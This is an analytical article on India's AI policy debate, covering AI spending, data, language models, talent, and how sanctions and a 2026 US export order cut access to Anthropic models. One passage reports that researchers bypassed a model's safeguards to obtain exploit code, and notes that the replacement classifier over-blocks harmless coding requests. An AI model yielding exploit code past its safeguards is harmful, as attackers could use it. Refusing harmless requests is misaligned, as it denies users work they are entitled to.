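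American companies own all four apps, so almost all of this money leaves India. Apple and Google, which run the app stores, take a commission on it. At the April–June quarter's rate, spending in the four apps would total about ₹800 crore a year. Punjabi Jagran's headline gives a similar figure, ₹1,000 crore, for what foreign companies earn from AI in India.

That is less than HCLTech alone invested in Sarvam, and it can hardly cover the cost of serving a few hundred million people. American investors are paying for much of India's use of AI, which suits Nilekani's plan while this lasts. Raghavan objects that this is dumping, because an Indian company can't easily charge for something a richer competitor gives away.

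### What companies pay for

Indian companies don't spend much on AI either. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, told Business Today in March 2026 that enterprise spending in India was "perhaps tens of millions of dollars, and low hundreds of million at best". He put the potential market at tens of billions. Lightspeed has invested in Sarvam, so he has an interest in describing the market as still open to newcomers, but no obvious reason to understate its present size.

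The same Business Today article quotes Nipun Kalra of the consultancy BCG on a projected Indian AI market of $17 billion by 2027. It's hard to see how spending could grow that much in a year or so, so the projection probably includes a good deal more, such as hardware and work for foreign clients, than what Indian companies pay for AI software.

A World Bank survey supports the lower estimate. *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (Basu, 2026) reports that 23.4 per cent of Indian firms use AI and 3.5 per cent pay for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 42.7 and 23.1 per cent in the United States. More than half of the American firms that use AI therefore pay for it, compared with about one in seven of the Indian ones. The rest presumably rely on free versions, which may be adequate for drafting a letter to a supplier, but firms are unlikely to use them to run billing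 or customer service.

The World Bank also scores countries on an index of AI adoption, which covers whether firms buy AI software, use advanced applications and put AI into their core work. India scored 0.27 and the United States 0.85.

Private investment in Indian AI rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $4.1 billion in 2025, many times what Mohapatra estimates Indian companies spend on AI. Investors often put money in before there is much revenue, but the demand they are betting on hasn't yet appeared in India.

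Rediff's *India's AI Professionals Redefine Workflows, Outpacing Global Peers* (2026) reports that, in Microsoft's Work Trend Index, 32 per cent of Indians who use AI at work have agents carry out tasks with several steps, the highest share of any country and double the global average. Microsoft sells such agents, and it names Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro among the keen adopters. The finding is compatible with the World Bank's because it only covers people who already use AI at work. A programmer at Infosys may use AI more intensively than one in Ohio while most Indian firms don't use it at all.

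The share of enterprise money that goes abroad is harder to estimate. If an Indian bank buys a customer-service agent from an Indian company that runs it on an American model, the Indian company keeps part of the fee and pays the rest to the model maker and a cloud provider. Mohapatra's estimate doesn't separate these payments. He thinks Indian suppliers have an advantage in banking and government, where rules often require local data and hosting, but that they don't win by default because large companies compare them directly with the foreign cloud providers.

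Ufuk Akcigit, an economist working on the World Bank's 2026 report on AI and development, said at the New Delhi summit in February that small firms can now buy tools that only big companies used to have. But he thinks only a few companies will be able to build the underlying models, because building them takes so much computing power, data and talent, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Drives Innovation and Economic Growth* (2026). If he's right, many Indian companies could sell applications, but they would compete hard with each other while buying their main input, the models, from a few suppliers. That would make it hard for them to capture most of the value, as Nilekani hopes they will.

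### What public services have achieved

Revenue is a poor measure of the value of some of the uses Nilekani cares about most. A farmer who gets a good weather forecast will tell the neighbours, so a private company would struggle to charge for forecasts. Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics, told the same session that governments and development banks should therefore pay for such AI services.

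His main example was that India sent AI weather forecasts to 38 million farmers during an unpredictable monsoon season. The forecasts correctly predicted that the rains would reach Kerala and the south early and then stall. A farmer warned of the stall can wait to transplant rice seedlings, which might die in the dry spell if planted with the first rain. In a survey, farmers reported changing when they transplanted or which seeds they used.

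Kremer also described how to judge such a project in four stages:

1. Check that the model is accurate.
2. Test whether it helps the people who use it.
3. Find out whether the benefit survives when the service reaches millions.
4. Keep improving it.

The forecasts did well at the first stage in that season. At the second stage, the survey suggests that farmers acted on them, though some might have changed their plans anyway after looking at the sky or talking to a neighbour. The evidence Kremer gave doesn't show whether their harvests or incomes rose. To find out, the government could send forecasts to a random half of the villages in a district first and compare their harvests with those of the other half.

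There is even less evidence on MahaVISTAAR and Amul's farm-advice service. Both are meant for millions of farmers, but the figures measure only their reach, not how often farmers ask for advice, whether the answers are right or whether anyone earns more by following them.

The clearest measured effect of AI comes from tax collection. Iqbal Dhaliwal of J-PAL, a research centre best known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, described a machine-learning system that helped an Indian tax authority find fraudulent firms. It raised the identification rate from 38 to 55 per cent at low cost, but officials refused to extend it. According to Dhaliwal, the system threatened their power by taking away their discretion over which firms to pursue.

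This case supports Nilekani's view that institutions are usually the bottleneck. The model worked, so a better one, Indian or American, wouldn't have changed the outcome. But the case counts against his expectation that India will overcome that bottleneck faster than other countries because of its experience with Aadhaar and UPI, since an Indian institution turned down a cheap, proven tool. Farm services may have an easier time, since officials have less to lose when a farmer gets better advice. Dhaliwal's rule is that a tool succeeds only if it meets a real demand and saves time for the staff who use it.

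### Is India the use-case capital yet?

Nilekani has never set a precise test for the title, and India's position depends heavily on which one a reader chooses.

The number of users is the easiest measure of which country leads in using AI, and the most favourable to India. India has the most AI users in the world, or close to it. This is mostly because of its large population, and the share of Indians who use AI is about average. The United Arab Emirates has the highest share, at four times India's.

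A better test is whether AI has raised incomes or improved services. This is closest to what Nilekani promises when he talks about farmers and patients, but so far India has little evidence of either. World Bank researchers estimate that AI could strongly complement the worker in 15 to 16 per cent of South Asian jobs, for example by helping a nurse with an unfamiliar illness, but that figure measures potential rather than actual gains. To claim the lead on this test, India would need a service that reaches millions and has results from a proper trial. The weather forecasts are probably the best candidate, since they already reach millions and a trial would be fairly simple to run.

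India could also lead by selling applications to other countries. Indian companies already earn more from AI abroad than they spend on it at home. Infosys's AI services bring in roughly $1 billion a year, mostly from foreign clients, while Mohapatra's highest figure for all enterprise AI spending in India is a few hundred million dollars. But much of what Infosys earns pays for engineers to fit other companies' models into clients' systems. An application built for Indian needs and then used elsewhere would be better evidence for Nilekani's idea. An early example is the farm-advice service that his colleagues adapted for Ethiopia.

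## Why does Raghavan say India needs its own models, compute and talent?

At the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November 2026, Raghavan said many people were proud that India was the largest user of ChatGPT. "But that is not a good thing," he added, according to Business Standard.

Raghavan had made a milder case in August 2025. In *India needs a sovereign AI ecosystem*, a column for Business Today, he wrote that India should seek "control, resilience, and relevance on the global stage" without cutting itself off from other countries. He also called for cheaper inference and for AI that runs close to its users. By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he was warning that India could become a "digital colony", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The American order came four months later and strengthened a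 case he was already making.

Raghavan gives four main reasons: AI will be too important to leave under foreign control, foreign services learn from Indian data, Indian languages need models made for them, and people learn to build models only by building them. A reader can accept some and reject others, and they don't all lead to the same policy.

### Control over a basic technology

In the column, Raghavan describes foundation models as a new layer of infrastructure for schools, government, finance and science. He thinks a country of India's size should build its own models as well as adopt other people's. In February he said that the largest model and the fastest chip were "transitory technical advantages" and that sovereignty mattered more in the long run.

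Nilekani and Raghavan both think that leads in AI are short-lived. Nilekani therefore sees little reason for India to own a model, since another supplier will soon match today's best one. Raghavan concludes instead that today's rankings shouldn't be discouraging, because he thinks the lasting advantage is a country's ability to build the next model.

But countries import plenty of infrastructure without becoming colonies. Nearly all Indian smartphones run Google's or Apple's software, including the ones people use for UPI. Dependence does harm when a supplier can do something the buyer can't easily undo, such as withdrawing the product, raising its price or changing how it behaves.

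The warning about prices came from Tanuj Bhojwani, who wrote the 2023 essay on AI use with Nilekani. He told Outlook Business' *Changemakers 2024* that foreign companies would eventually have to recover their costs, and "all that will happen in dollars." He also expected cloud companies to bundle AI with their other services, locking customers into paying for both. An Indian model would give those customers an alternative, but so would a Chinese open-weight model on an Indian company's servers. The risk of higher prices is therefore a reason to have alternatives, but not necessarily to train them in India.

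How a model behaves is a better reason for wanting control over it. Shaastra, a magazine published by IIT Madras, says, for example, that AI systems in India must be trained to show national borders as the government recognises them. A ministry could hardly use a chatbot in schools if it drew Kashmir differently from the official map. Engineers could probably fix that by adjusting an open-weight model, but they would have to find its other problems too, and they know more about what went into a model if they chose its training data. Still, whoever controls a model's answers about borders can also control its answers about the government. Raghavan writes about control by "India", but a minister, a company and a citizen might each want the model to answer differently.

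### Does India export its data?

Raghavan compares AI to the colonial cotton trade. A hundred years ago, he said in Bengaluru, India exported cotton and imported cloth, and now "we are exporting data and importing intelligence". When someone in India asks a foreign chatbot a question, the data leaves the country and the chatbot's owner uses it to train its models. The models get better, so more people use them and supply more data.

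Whether companies train on the data depends on the kind of account. OpenAI's 2025 terms allowed it to train on conversations from free and personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched this off. It didn't train on data from business customers, or from developers who connected their own software to its models, unless they agreed. That year, Anthropic began asking people with personal Claude accounts whether it could train on their chats, but the change didn't apply to business customers. Google also treated personal Gemini chats differently from those of companies that paid for its Workspace software.

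Raghavan's claim is therefore broadly right about people with free accounts, such as students, but mostly wrong about businesses with contracts, such as banks. In India, free users are by far the larger group. Even among Indian firms that use AI, about six in seven don't pay for it, according to the World Bank's survey. If their employees use free accounts, a good deal of business information probably falls under the consumer terms too.

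The comparison with cotton is weaker. A farmer who sold a bale no longer had it, while someone who types a question into ChatGPT loses nothing. A Marathi speaker may even get a better service later because other Marathi speakers used it first. The British also sold their cloth at a profit, whereas American companies give most Indians their chatbots for free.

India does lose the chance to learn from the conversations. OpenAI can study what hundreds of millions of Indians ask and where its answers fail, but no Indian company can. *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, makes the same point about data in general, noting that most of what Indians produce online sits inside platforms that global technology companies own. The paper reports that even Sarvam had to train on synthetic data because it couldn't get enough real data. In June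 2026 Raghavan made a more careful and convincing version of the cotton argument when he told Agarwal that relying on foreign platforms could limit India's ability to improve its own models.

Sarvam has some conversations of its own. Raghavan said in February that its systems handled more than a million minutes of voice calls a day in 11 Indian languages, and that about 20 non-profit organisations had made 10 million minutes of calls in a month. If Sarvam can train on such calls, it has a source of rural speech that OpenAI probably lacks. The callers would then be supplying data to a company in Bengaluru instead of San Francisco, but they would have just as much reason to ask about its terms.

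India could also keep its data at home without training a model. An Indian hospital that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers sends nothing to China. Parliament could require companies to ask users before training on their chats. The "digital colony" argument is therefore mainly about services that foreign companies run, and much less about where a model was trained.

Keeping data in India does not make it safe either. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan describe underground markets that sell prompts and responses taken from companies that run AI models, reportedly for about $1,000 a terabyte. Some of it contains the network addresses of core banking systems. They add that India has no mature security standard for companies that run AI models, so a bank that moved from an American provider to an Indian one could be less protected.

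### Models made for Indian languages and voice

Raghavan said in Bengaluru that almost 57 per cent of people preferred to use AI in their own language. He accepted that foreign models had improved in Indian languages, but said that most AI was still "English first" and that AI for India had to be native to Indian languages. Like Nilekani, he also wanted voice to be the main way people use AI.

The difficulty goes well beyond the 22 official languages. Raghavan likes to say that the way Indians speak changes every 50 kilometres, and fieldwork supports the general idea. Ghosh, a speech researcher, told Shaastra that the Telugu of Visakhapatnam was very different from that of Anantapur or Guntur, so he collected recordings by district instead of by language. People also sometimes mislabel their own speech. Someone who speaks Angika, a language of eastern India, may claim to speak Maithili because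 it has more prestige. Many speakers also mix languages within a sentence.

Developers can't solve this by translating English material, Shaastra points out, because translations miss how native speakers talk. Some Indian languages also have little written text or no consistent spelling, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

This shows that India needs more recordings and text, but it doesn't show who should train models on them. If the government pays for a collection of Angika speech and publishes it, Google can use it as easily as Sarvam can. Nilekani gives the example of an open speech collection that both Meta and Sarvam use, which suggests that this already happens.

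A better argument for Indian developers is that a company whose whole business is in India has more reason to make its models work well in Indian languages. The average Indian user spends about a rupee a month in the ChatGPT app, so OpenAI has little commercial reason to support Angika well. But the same economics affects Sarvam. CIOL, an Indian technology news site, reports that much of the training effort for Sarvam's two large models went into text in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Amodei likewise said Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had improved in ten Indic languages. Sarvam aims to cover all 22 official languages, but neither company is likely to make money from the smallest ones, so public money will probably have to pay for those, whoever builds the models.

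Instead of building a model from scratch, engineers can take a foreign open-weight model and continue training it on Indian text. This saves a great deal of money because the model retains most of what it has learned about science, law and programming. But it also keeps the original tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, which its developers may have designed mainly for English or Chinese. If that tokeniser splits an Odia word into six tokens where an Indian design would need two, each answer in Odia takes longer and costs more. Engineers can replace the tokeniser, but the model then has to relearn part of what it knew.

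A fair test would give two teams the same Indian data and computing budget. One team would adapt an open-weight model and the other would train one from scratch. Native speakers would then judge the answers without knowing which model produced them. For widely spoken languages, the adapted model would probably win at first because it starts with a lot of general knowledge. Training from scratch makes more sense for a team that expects to build several generations of models and wants to choose the tokeniser, data and design itself.

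### Skills that come only from building

Raghavan's fourth reason, perhaps his best, is that India must understand AI "from the foundational level", as he said in February. His co-founder Pratyush Kumar treats this as a measure of progress. He told Business Today that Sarvam tried to develop in-house as much as it could of the knowledge needed for a competitive language model.

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* shows some of what this knowledge includes. The company's engineers prepared the training data, worked on the tokeniser and the design of the models, and wrote low-level code to make them run efficiently on hardware ranging from large GPUs to laptops. The training used 4,096 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, according to Business Today. In a blog post that CIOL quotes, the company wrote that it was now "ready to scale to significantly larger and more capable models".

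Engineers who adapt an open-weight model learn many of the same skills as those who train one from scratch, such as cleaning data, teaching the model to follow instructions, testing it in each language and serving it cheaply to many users. A bank or a state government needs little more than that. But these engineers don't learn how to choose a design and a mix of data for a new model, or how to work out why a training run has gone wrong after three weeks.

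An opponent could call this argument circular, since knowing how to train large models is mainly useful for training more of them. If India never needs to, it will have paid for a skill it doesn't use. Raghavan's best reply is that nobody knows in advance whether India will need the skill, and it takes years to acquire. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, for instance, a team that had only adapted them would have to start learning to train its own. People who have trained a model should also be better at judging what a foreign supplier tells them.

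However, developers who build a model from scratch can still use other companies' work. Raghavan said that Sarvam's models had "no data dependency on anyone else", yet NVIDIA lists its own Nemotron datasets and NeMo software among the products Sarvam used, and CIOL reports that the larger model uses an attention technique similar to DeepSeek's. Most developers borrow in this way, and engineers learn from doing it. But Raghavan's claim was too strong, and a government that took it literally might overestimate how independent Sarvam is.

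The benefit to India also depends on how widely the knowledge spreads. Raghavan said at Outlook Business' *AI Summit 2026* that he wanted to inspire other developers and start-ups to show what they could build from India. Publishing the finished models helps them a little, but they would learn much more if Sarvam also published its failed experiments, or if its engineers went on to teach or start companies.

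### Catching up, and national champions

Raghavan wants India to catch up, but he also says technical leads are transitory. These views are consistent if catching up means staying close enough to use the latest methods, even if India doesn't have the best model in any given month.

Sarvam plans to launch a model with a trillion parameters, nearly ten times as many as its biggest model so far. In November, Raghavan said it would be for coding, cybersecurity, biomolecules and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), which small models couldn't handle. These uses have little in common with answering a farmer's question about yellow leaves, so he and Nilekani could both be right. Nilekani's view concerns the models that public services need, while Raghavan argues that an Indian drug company or a cybersecurity agency needs something stronger.

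Other Indian AI founders disagree with him. Ankush Sabharwal, who runs CoRover.ai and its BharatGPT service, thinks India's opportunity is in practical applications and smaller specialised models, according to exchange4media's *BharatGPT Founder's Warning* (2026). Jaspreet Bindra, founder of AI & Beyond, praised Sarvam's work on a small budget but told Business Today that "sometimes we take too much pride in frugality". He thinks such teams could do far more with proper funding.

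Raghavan wants that funding to go to a handful of "national champions". The argument for choosing only a few is mostly technical. A large training run needs thousands of GPUs working together for weeks. If the government divided 4,000 GPUs equally among 40 start-ups, each would get 100, and none could train a large model in a reasonable time.

The government already concentrates its support, though on more than a handful of companies. The government's Press Information Bureau lists Sarvam among 12 organisations that the IndiaAI Mission chose to build foundation models. Model builders had received about 83 per cent of the mission's committed computing subsidies by early October 2026, according to an analysis by the news site ThePrint that Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite. They accept that foundation models are a legitimate priority but argue that an industry needs many companies that can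 compete, fail and try again.

A national champion can fairly easily become a protected failure. Officials announce that a company will make India self-reliant, and then can't admit it has fallen behind without embarrassing themselves. They give it more money, and ministries have to buy its products. Raghavan wants long-term capital, the state as an early customer and action against free foreign services. Each request can be defended separately, but granting all of them would increase this risk by weakening most of the pressures that make a company notice when its product isn't good enough.

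Sarvam's goals also make failure harder to spot. Kumar said in March that the company focused on "technical rather than financial goals", which is sensible for a young research company but gives taxpayers little to check. That focus may be changing. In November Sarvam appointed Sashikumar Sreedharan, the former head of Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) presents the appointment as a sign of new priorities and describes building a sustainable global business as the bigger test.

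The best way to avoid protecting companies that fail is to make their support conditional. In 2025, South Korea chose five teams to build national AI models and planned to drop the weakest at regular reviews until two were left. India could do something similar, using tests that the companies don't write themselves. Ministries could also compare Sarvam's products directly with those of foreign providers before buying, as large Indian companies do.

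Raghavan could add that private investors have risked their own money, and that Sarvam has published its two large models, so other Indian developers could keep using them if the company failed. The government could make publishing models a condition of every large grant, so that the public would still have them if a funded company failed. But published models quickly become outdated, and the people who know how to replace them might leave.

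### "These tokens should run on our infrastructure first"

GPUs have to do work for every token a model reads or writes, and Raghavan wants as much of this work as possible to happen in India. Sarvam has already arranged long-term access to GPUs, although he told Agarwal it might need more.

The GPUs come from abroad. "We are not in that race today," Raghavan told Business Today in March. He said India would have to import chips, though this might change in perhaps five years. He also admitted that India wasn't yet good at running imported systems efficiently at scale. BasisPoint Insight's *India's Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam's Round* points out that Sarvam relies on American venture capital as well as foreign chips, and calls it ironic that countries are becoming more dependent as they pursue sovereign AI.

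Still, the location of imported chips matters. If they are in Hyderabad, Indian courts have authority over the data centre, Indian engineers learn to run it and customers can pay in rupees. Raghavan's demand makes sense as a first step, though India would still depend on foreign chips.

Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that lets developers and companies run AI models on GPUs in India, in the same week as Raghavan's Bengaluru speech. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that six of the service's eight models were Chinese and only one was Sarvam's own. The Chinese models came from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Alibaba. *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that critics objected because Sarvam had been one of the main advocates of Indian AI independence.

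Bordoloi defends the decision as a way to "keep the lights on" while Sarvam does the slower work of research. He also thinks the critics are partly right, because public money may be subsidising GPUs that mostly run Chinese models. That depends on which GPUs Sarvam uses for the service and who paid for them, and the company could settle the question by publishing the figures.

Token Factory is consistent with Raghavan's call for Indian compute, since it runs models in India. It fits less well with his call for Indian models. A customer who chooses DeepSeek through Token Factory gets Indian hosting and a capable model without waiting for India to catch up, which is close to what Nilekani recommends. Raghavan would probably answer that the customer still depends on DeepSeek to publish the next version. That's true, but most customers won't pay more for an Indian model today to avoid that dependence.

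### Who would build the models?

Sarvam employed just over 200 people in June 2026. Kumar told Business Today in March that 30 to 40 of them worked on models, with a core group of about 15 building the large language models. In February, Raghavan had presented the small team as proof of how much talent India has. He said "these kids" had built the models and that much bigger things could happen with the right support.

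But if about 15 people hold most of Sarvam's experience in training large models, a foreign rival could badly damage the company by hiring five of them. Raghavan calls his team the strongest in the country but wants to add "world-class talent" from abroad, so he evidently doesn't think India has enough such people yet.

Suri's paper supports him on that. India's developer community on the code-sharing site GitHub is the world's second largest, but relatively few Indians do advanced AI research in India. A student who might go on to such work typically takes a first degree at an institution like an IIT, goes to graduate school in the United States or Europe, and then takes a job there. Raghavan began the same way, earning a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, but later returned to India.

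The best-known figures on where AI researchers go come from MacroPolo, an American think tank whose Global AI Talent Tracker covers people who publish at a leading AI conference. Nearly all the Indian researchers it counted in 2019 had left the country. By 2022, Suri notes, almost 20 per cent had stayed. That figure predates Sarvam and the boom that followed ChatGPT. Since then, Indian companies have started to offer more interesting work, while American companies have had far more money to spend on salaries. It isn't obvious which has had more effect on where researchers go.

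In October 2026 Raghavan also urged students to experiment, learn new skills and build sovereign AI systems, according to Business Today's *India risks becoming a 'digital colony' without its own AI foundations* (2026). But students who want to do research also need GPUs and good supervisors. India spends about 0.65 per cent of its GDP on research and development, compared with 3.5 per cent in the United States, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. ThePrint's analysis found that researchers, students and fellows received just 0.8 per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's computing subsidies, with some getting only ₹18.

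Raghavan's call for national champions could conflict with his call for talent. GPUs that go to a champion aren't available to the university groups that train its future staff, unless the government makes the champion share them or buys more. Suri recommends four to six well-funded research centres that would pay internationally competitive salaries and bring some Indian researchers home.

The paper also cites Facebook's AI lab in Paris as an example of how to keep researchers in a country. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked there, later helped found Mistral, France's best-known AI model company. As Raghavan would expect, they had learned to build large models by building them, but an American company had paid for that work.

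## Can India lose access to foreign AI, and would its own models protect it?

Raghavan's argument for Indian models depends partly on whether a foreign supplier could cut off India's access. His supporters usually cite two examples. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to the oil refiner Nayara Energy because of European sanctions, and in June 2026 the American order cut off access to Anthropic's two newest models. Both interruptions lasted less than three weeks, and an Indian language model would have helped little in either case.

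### How Nayara lost its email

Nayara runs a refinery at Vadinar in Gujarat and thousands of filling stations. S&P Global puts its share of India's refining capacity at about 8 per cent. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of Nayara, and on 18 July 2025 the European Union included Nayara in new sanctions on Russia's energy industry. Microsoft stopped its services to Nayara on 22 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

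Nayara's employees could no longer open their work email or the company data they needed daily, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). They turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, to stay in touch. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, complaining that it had lost access to its own data despite "fully paid-up licences", according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

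The court issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Microsoft had restored the services by the next hearing, two days later, and that Nayara withdrew its petition while keeping the right to return to court. The lawsuit may have led Microsoft to act sooner, but no judge ordered it to act. The court therefore never decided whether an American company could apply European sanctions to an Indian customer in this way.

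Rediff could replace Nayara's email within days, but it couldn't restore files stored on Microsoft's systems. An up-to-date copy of those files in India would have helped Nayara far more than an Indian language model. The refinery did cut production that month, but that was because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts. Still, a bank or hospital that relies on a foreign company's AI model could lose access in the same way, even if India had excellent relations with the United States.

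### The American order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strict safeguards and was on general sale. Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of cyber-defence partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic received the US government's directive three days later, at 5.21 pm in Washington, which was nearly 3 am on Saturday in India.

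Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Under those controls, letting a foreigner use restricted technology inside the United States can also count as an export.

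The US government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests are right, Washington cut India off from an American model over a capability that a freely available Chinese model also has.

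### What stopped working in India

Indian executives described the shutdown in strong terms. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, told NDTV that it was "an operational shock, not a policy abstraction" and that teams had lost access overnight. But neither he nor the other executives in the article named an Indian product that had failed or gave a figure for the damage. Fable had been on sale for three days, which isn't long enough for many companies to rebuild their work around it.

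Every other Claude model kept running, including Opus 4.8, the next strongest on general sale. The brokerage Kotak Institutional Equities had just compared Fable with other models. Fable scored 11 per cent higher than Opus 4.8 and 22 per cent higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of AI coding agents, according to Asianet Newsable's *New Claude Fable 5 AI a major disruption risk for IT firms*. It cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to FinTech BizNews' *AI Disruption Risks For IT Svcs Up By Claude Fable 5*. A programmer in India who went back to Opus 4.8 therefore lost some quality but still had a good assistant. Software set up to use Fable specifically would have failed until someone switched it to another model.

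The timing was awkward for Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT exporter, which had announced a partnership with Anthropic on 11 June (Reuters, *India’s TCS partners with Anthropic to drive enterprise AI scaling*, 2026). TCS would give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and build products with it for banks, insurers and other clients, according to Anthropic (2026). One of its British businesses, Diligenta, planned to use Claude to serve more than 22 million life insurance and pension policyholders.

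The partnership survived, although The Next Web had described the deal as "now in limbo" in *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. On 9 July TCS's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, listed the partnership among the quarter's achievements, with its 50,000 licences and early access to Claude models, according to the company's *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call* (2026). He also announced a partnership with the French company Mistral to build "sovereign and custom AI models" for businesses. An analyst on the call asked whether clients might turn to open models such as DeepSeek, but the reason given was overspending on tokens, not the risk of losing access.

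That outcome is close to what analysts predicted in Business Today (2026) four days after the order. They expected no immediate disruption because most AI projects at Indian IT companies were at an early stage and most large firms already had several suppliers. Prashant Yadav of the consultancy Amrop India said in Moneycontrol's *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms* (2026) that most work with AI doesn't need the latest frontier model.

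### What came back in July

On 26 June the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls this a partial reversal. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that neither Mythos nor Fable needed an export licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned to users worldwide, including in India, on 1 July.

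It came back with a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. In over 99 per cent of cases, the classifier blocks the technique that Amazon found, and it sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, which makes the product slightly less convenient for Indian programmers. Anthropic promised the US government early access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research. None of these commitments would give Indian customers warning of another order. American and Indian officials had discussed how to prevent abrupt cut-offs, according to the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026).

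India still couldn't get Mythos. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) attributes this to export restrictions that Washington had kept on the model, but that doesn't fit Lutnick's letter, which covered both models. Anthropic says it was still working with the government to widen access for partners at home and abroad. Either way, an Indian bank still needed Washington's approval in practice, so India can be left without a model even when no formal ban is in force.

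The partial return also suggests that a future cut-off could be worse for India than the one in June. Anthropic switched Fable off for everyone then, so a software company in Ohio lost it along with its competitor in Bengaluru. If Anthropic learns to check nationality reliably, a future order could cut off only the Bengaluru company. Indian exporters would then lose contracts to foreign competitors that still had the model.

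### Four users and four kinds of protection

The value of a domestic model depends on what the user relied on the foreign one for. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each protection would work if an American model suddenly became unavailable.

| User | Indian model | Open-weight foreign model on Indian hardware | Second foreign supplier | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software exporter with a coding assistant | Weak substitute so far | Good, if clients accept it | Best quality, but the same order may cover it | Use an older model, if one remains |
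| Government voice service | Good, especially for speech | Good for answers, less certain for speech | Good after tests in each language | Calls go unanswered |
| Bank's customer service | Good | Good | No help if sanctions target the bank | Customers wait for staff |
| Cyber-defence team | Weak | Useful for simpler flaws | Strongest, but likeliest to face limits | Attackers may find flaws first |

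A **software exporter** needs a strong coding model, and Sarvam's models were far behind Fable in June. The exporter's best option is another foreign supplier, preferably one outside the United States, because an order blocking all American models would cut off both Claude and GPT. Mistral gives TCS some of this protection. Gupta reports that Indian companies were also looking at the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they can run on their own hardware. But an American bank may not want its software written with a Chinese model, even if the model runs in India. Jaspreet Bindra of AI & Beyond warned that Washington might read widespread use of Chinese models as a geopolitical signal.

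For a **government voice service**, such as a farmer's advice line in Odia, Indian models make much more sense, because routine questions don't require a frontier model. An open-weight model could also write the answers, perhaps with an Indian model recognising the speech. The June order probably had no effect on such services, since a line meant to cost a rupee a call is unlikely to use one of the most expensive models. The Indian model would be a good fallback if a broader cut-off covered cheap foreign models too.

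For a **bank's customer service**, another risk is sanctions on the bank itself, like those on Nayara. A second American supplier wouldn't help, because it would face the same legal pressure as the first. An Indian or open-weight model would keep answering customers if it ran in India and the bank held its own copy of its records. An Indian model on an American company's cloud could still go down with everything else there. The bank would also have to set up its fallback in advance, because a new model needs testing and regulatory certification, as Gupta notes.

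A **cyber-defence team** has the strongest reason to want a frontier model, because it has to find weaknesses before attackers do. The Paypers reported that Infosys had to use Claude Opus 4.7 to search for weaknesses in Finacle, its widely used banking software, because it lacked access to Mythos. The government's cybersecurity agency was testing Aadhaar at the same time. India may have secured early access to Mythos for critical sectors just before the June order, as MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* reported, but a month later it was still asking to join Glasswing.

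S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said his staff were testing critical code with other models that were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". He didn't explain how they had measured this. If it meant that the other models would find 65 flaws in a system where Mythos would find 100, an attacker with Mythos would have 35 left to try. A farmer can manage with a model that is two-thirds as good, but in cybersecurity the flaws it misses may be the ones that matter. Only an Indian model close to the frontier would solve this problem, and India is further from having one than from having any other kind of model.

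### Do imported chips defeat the purpose?

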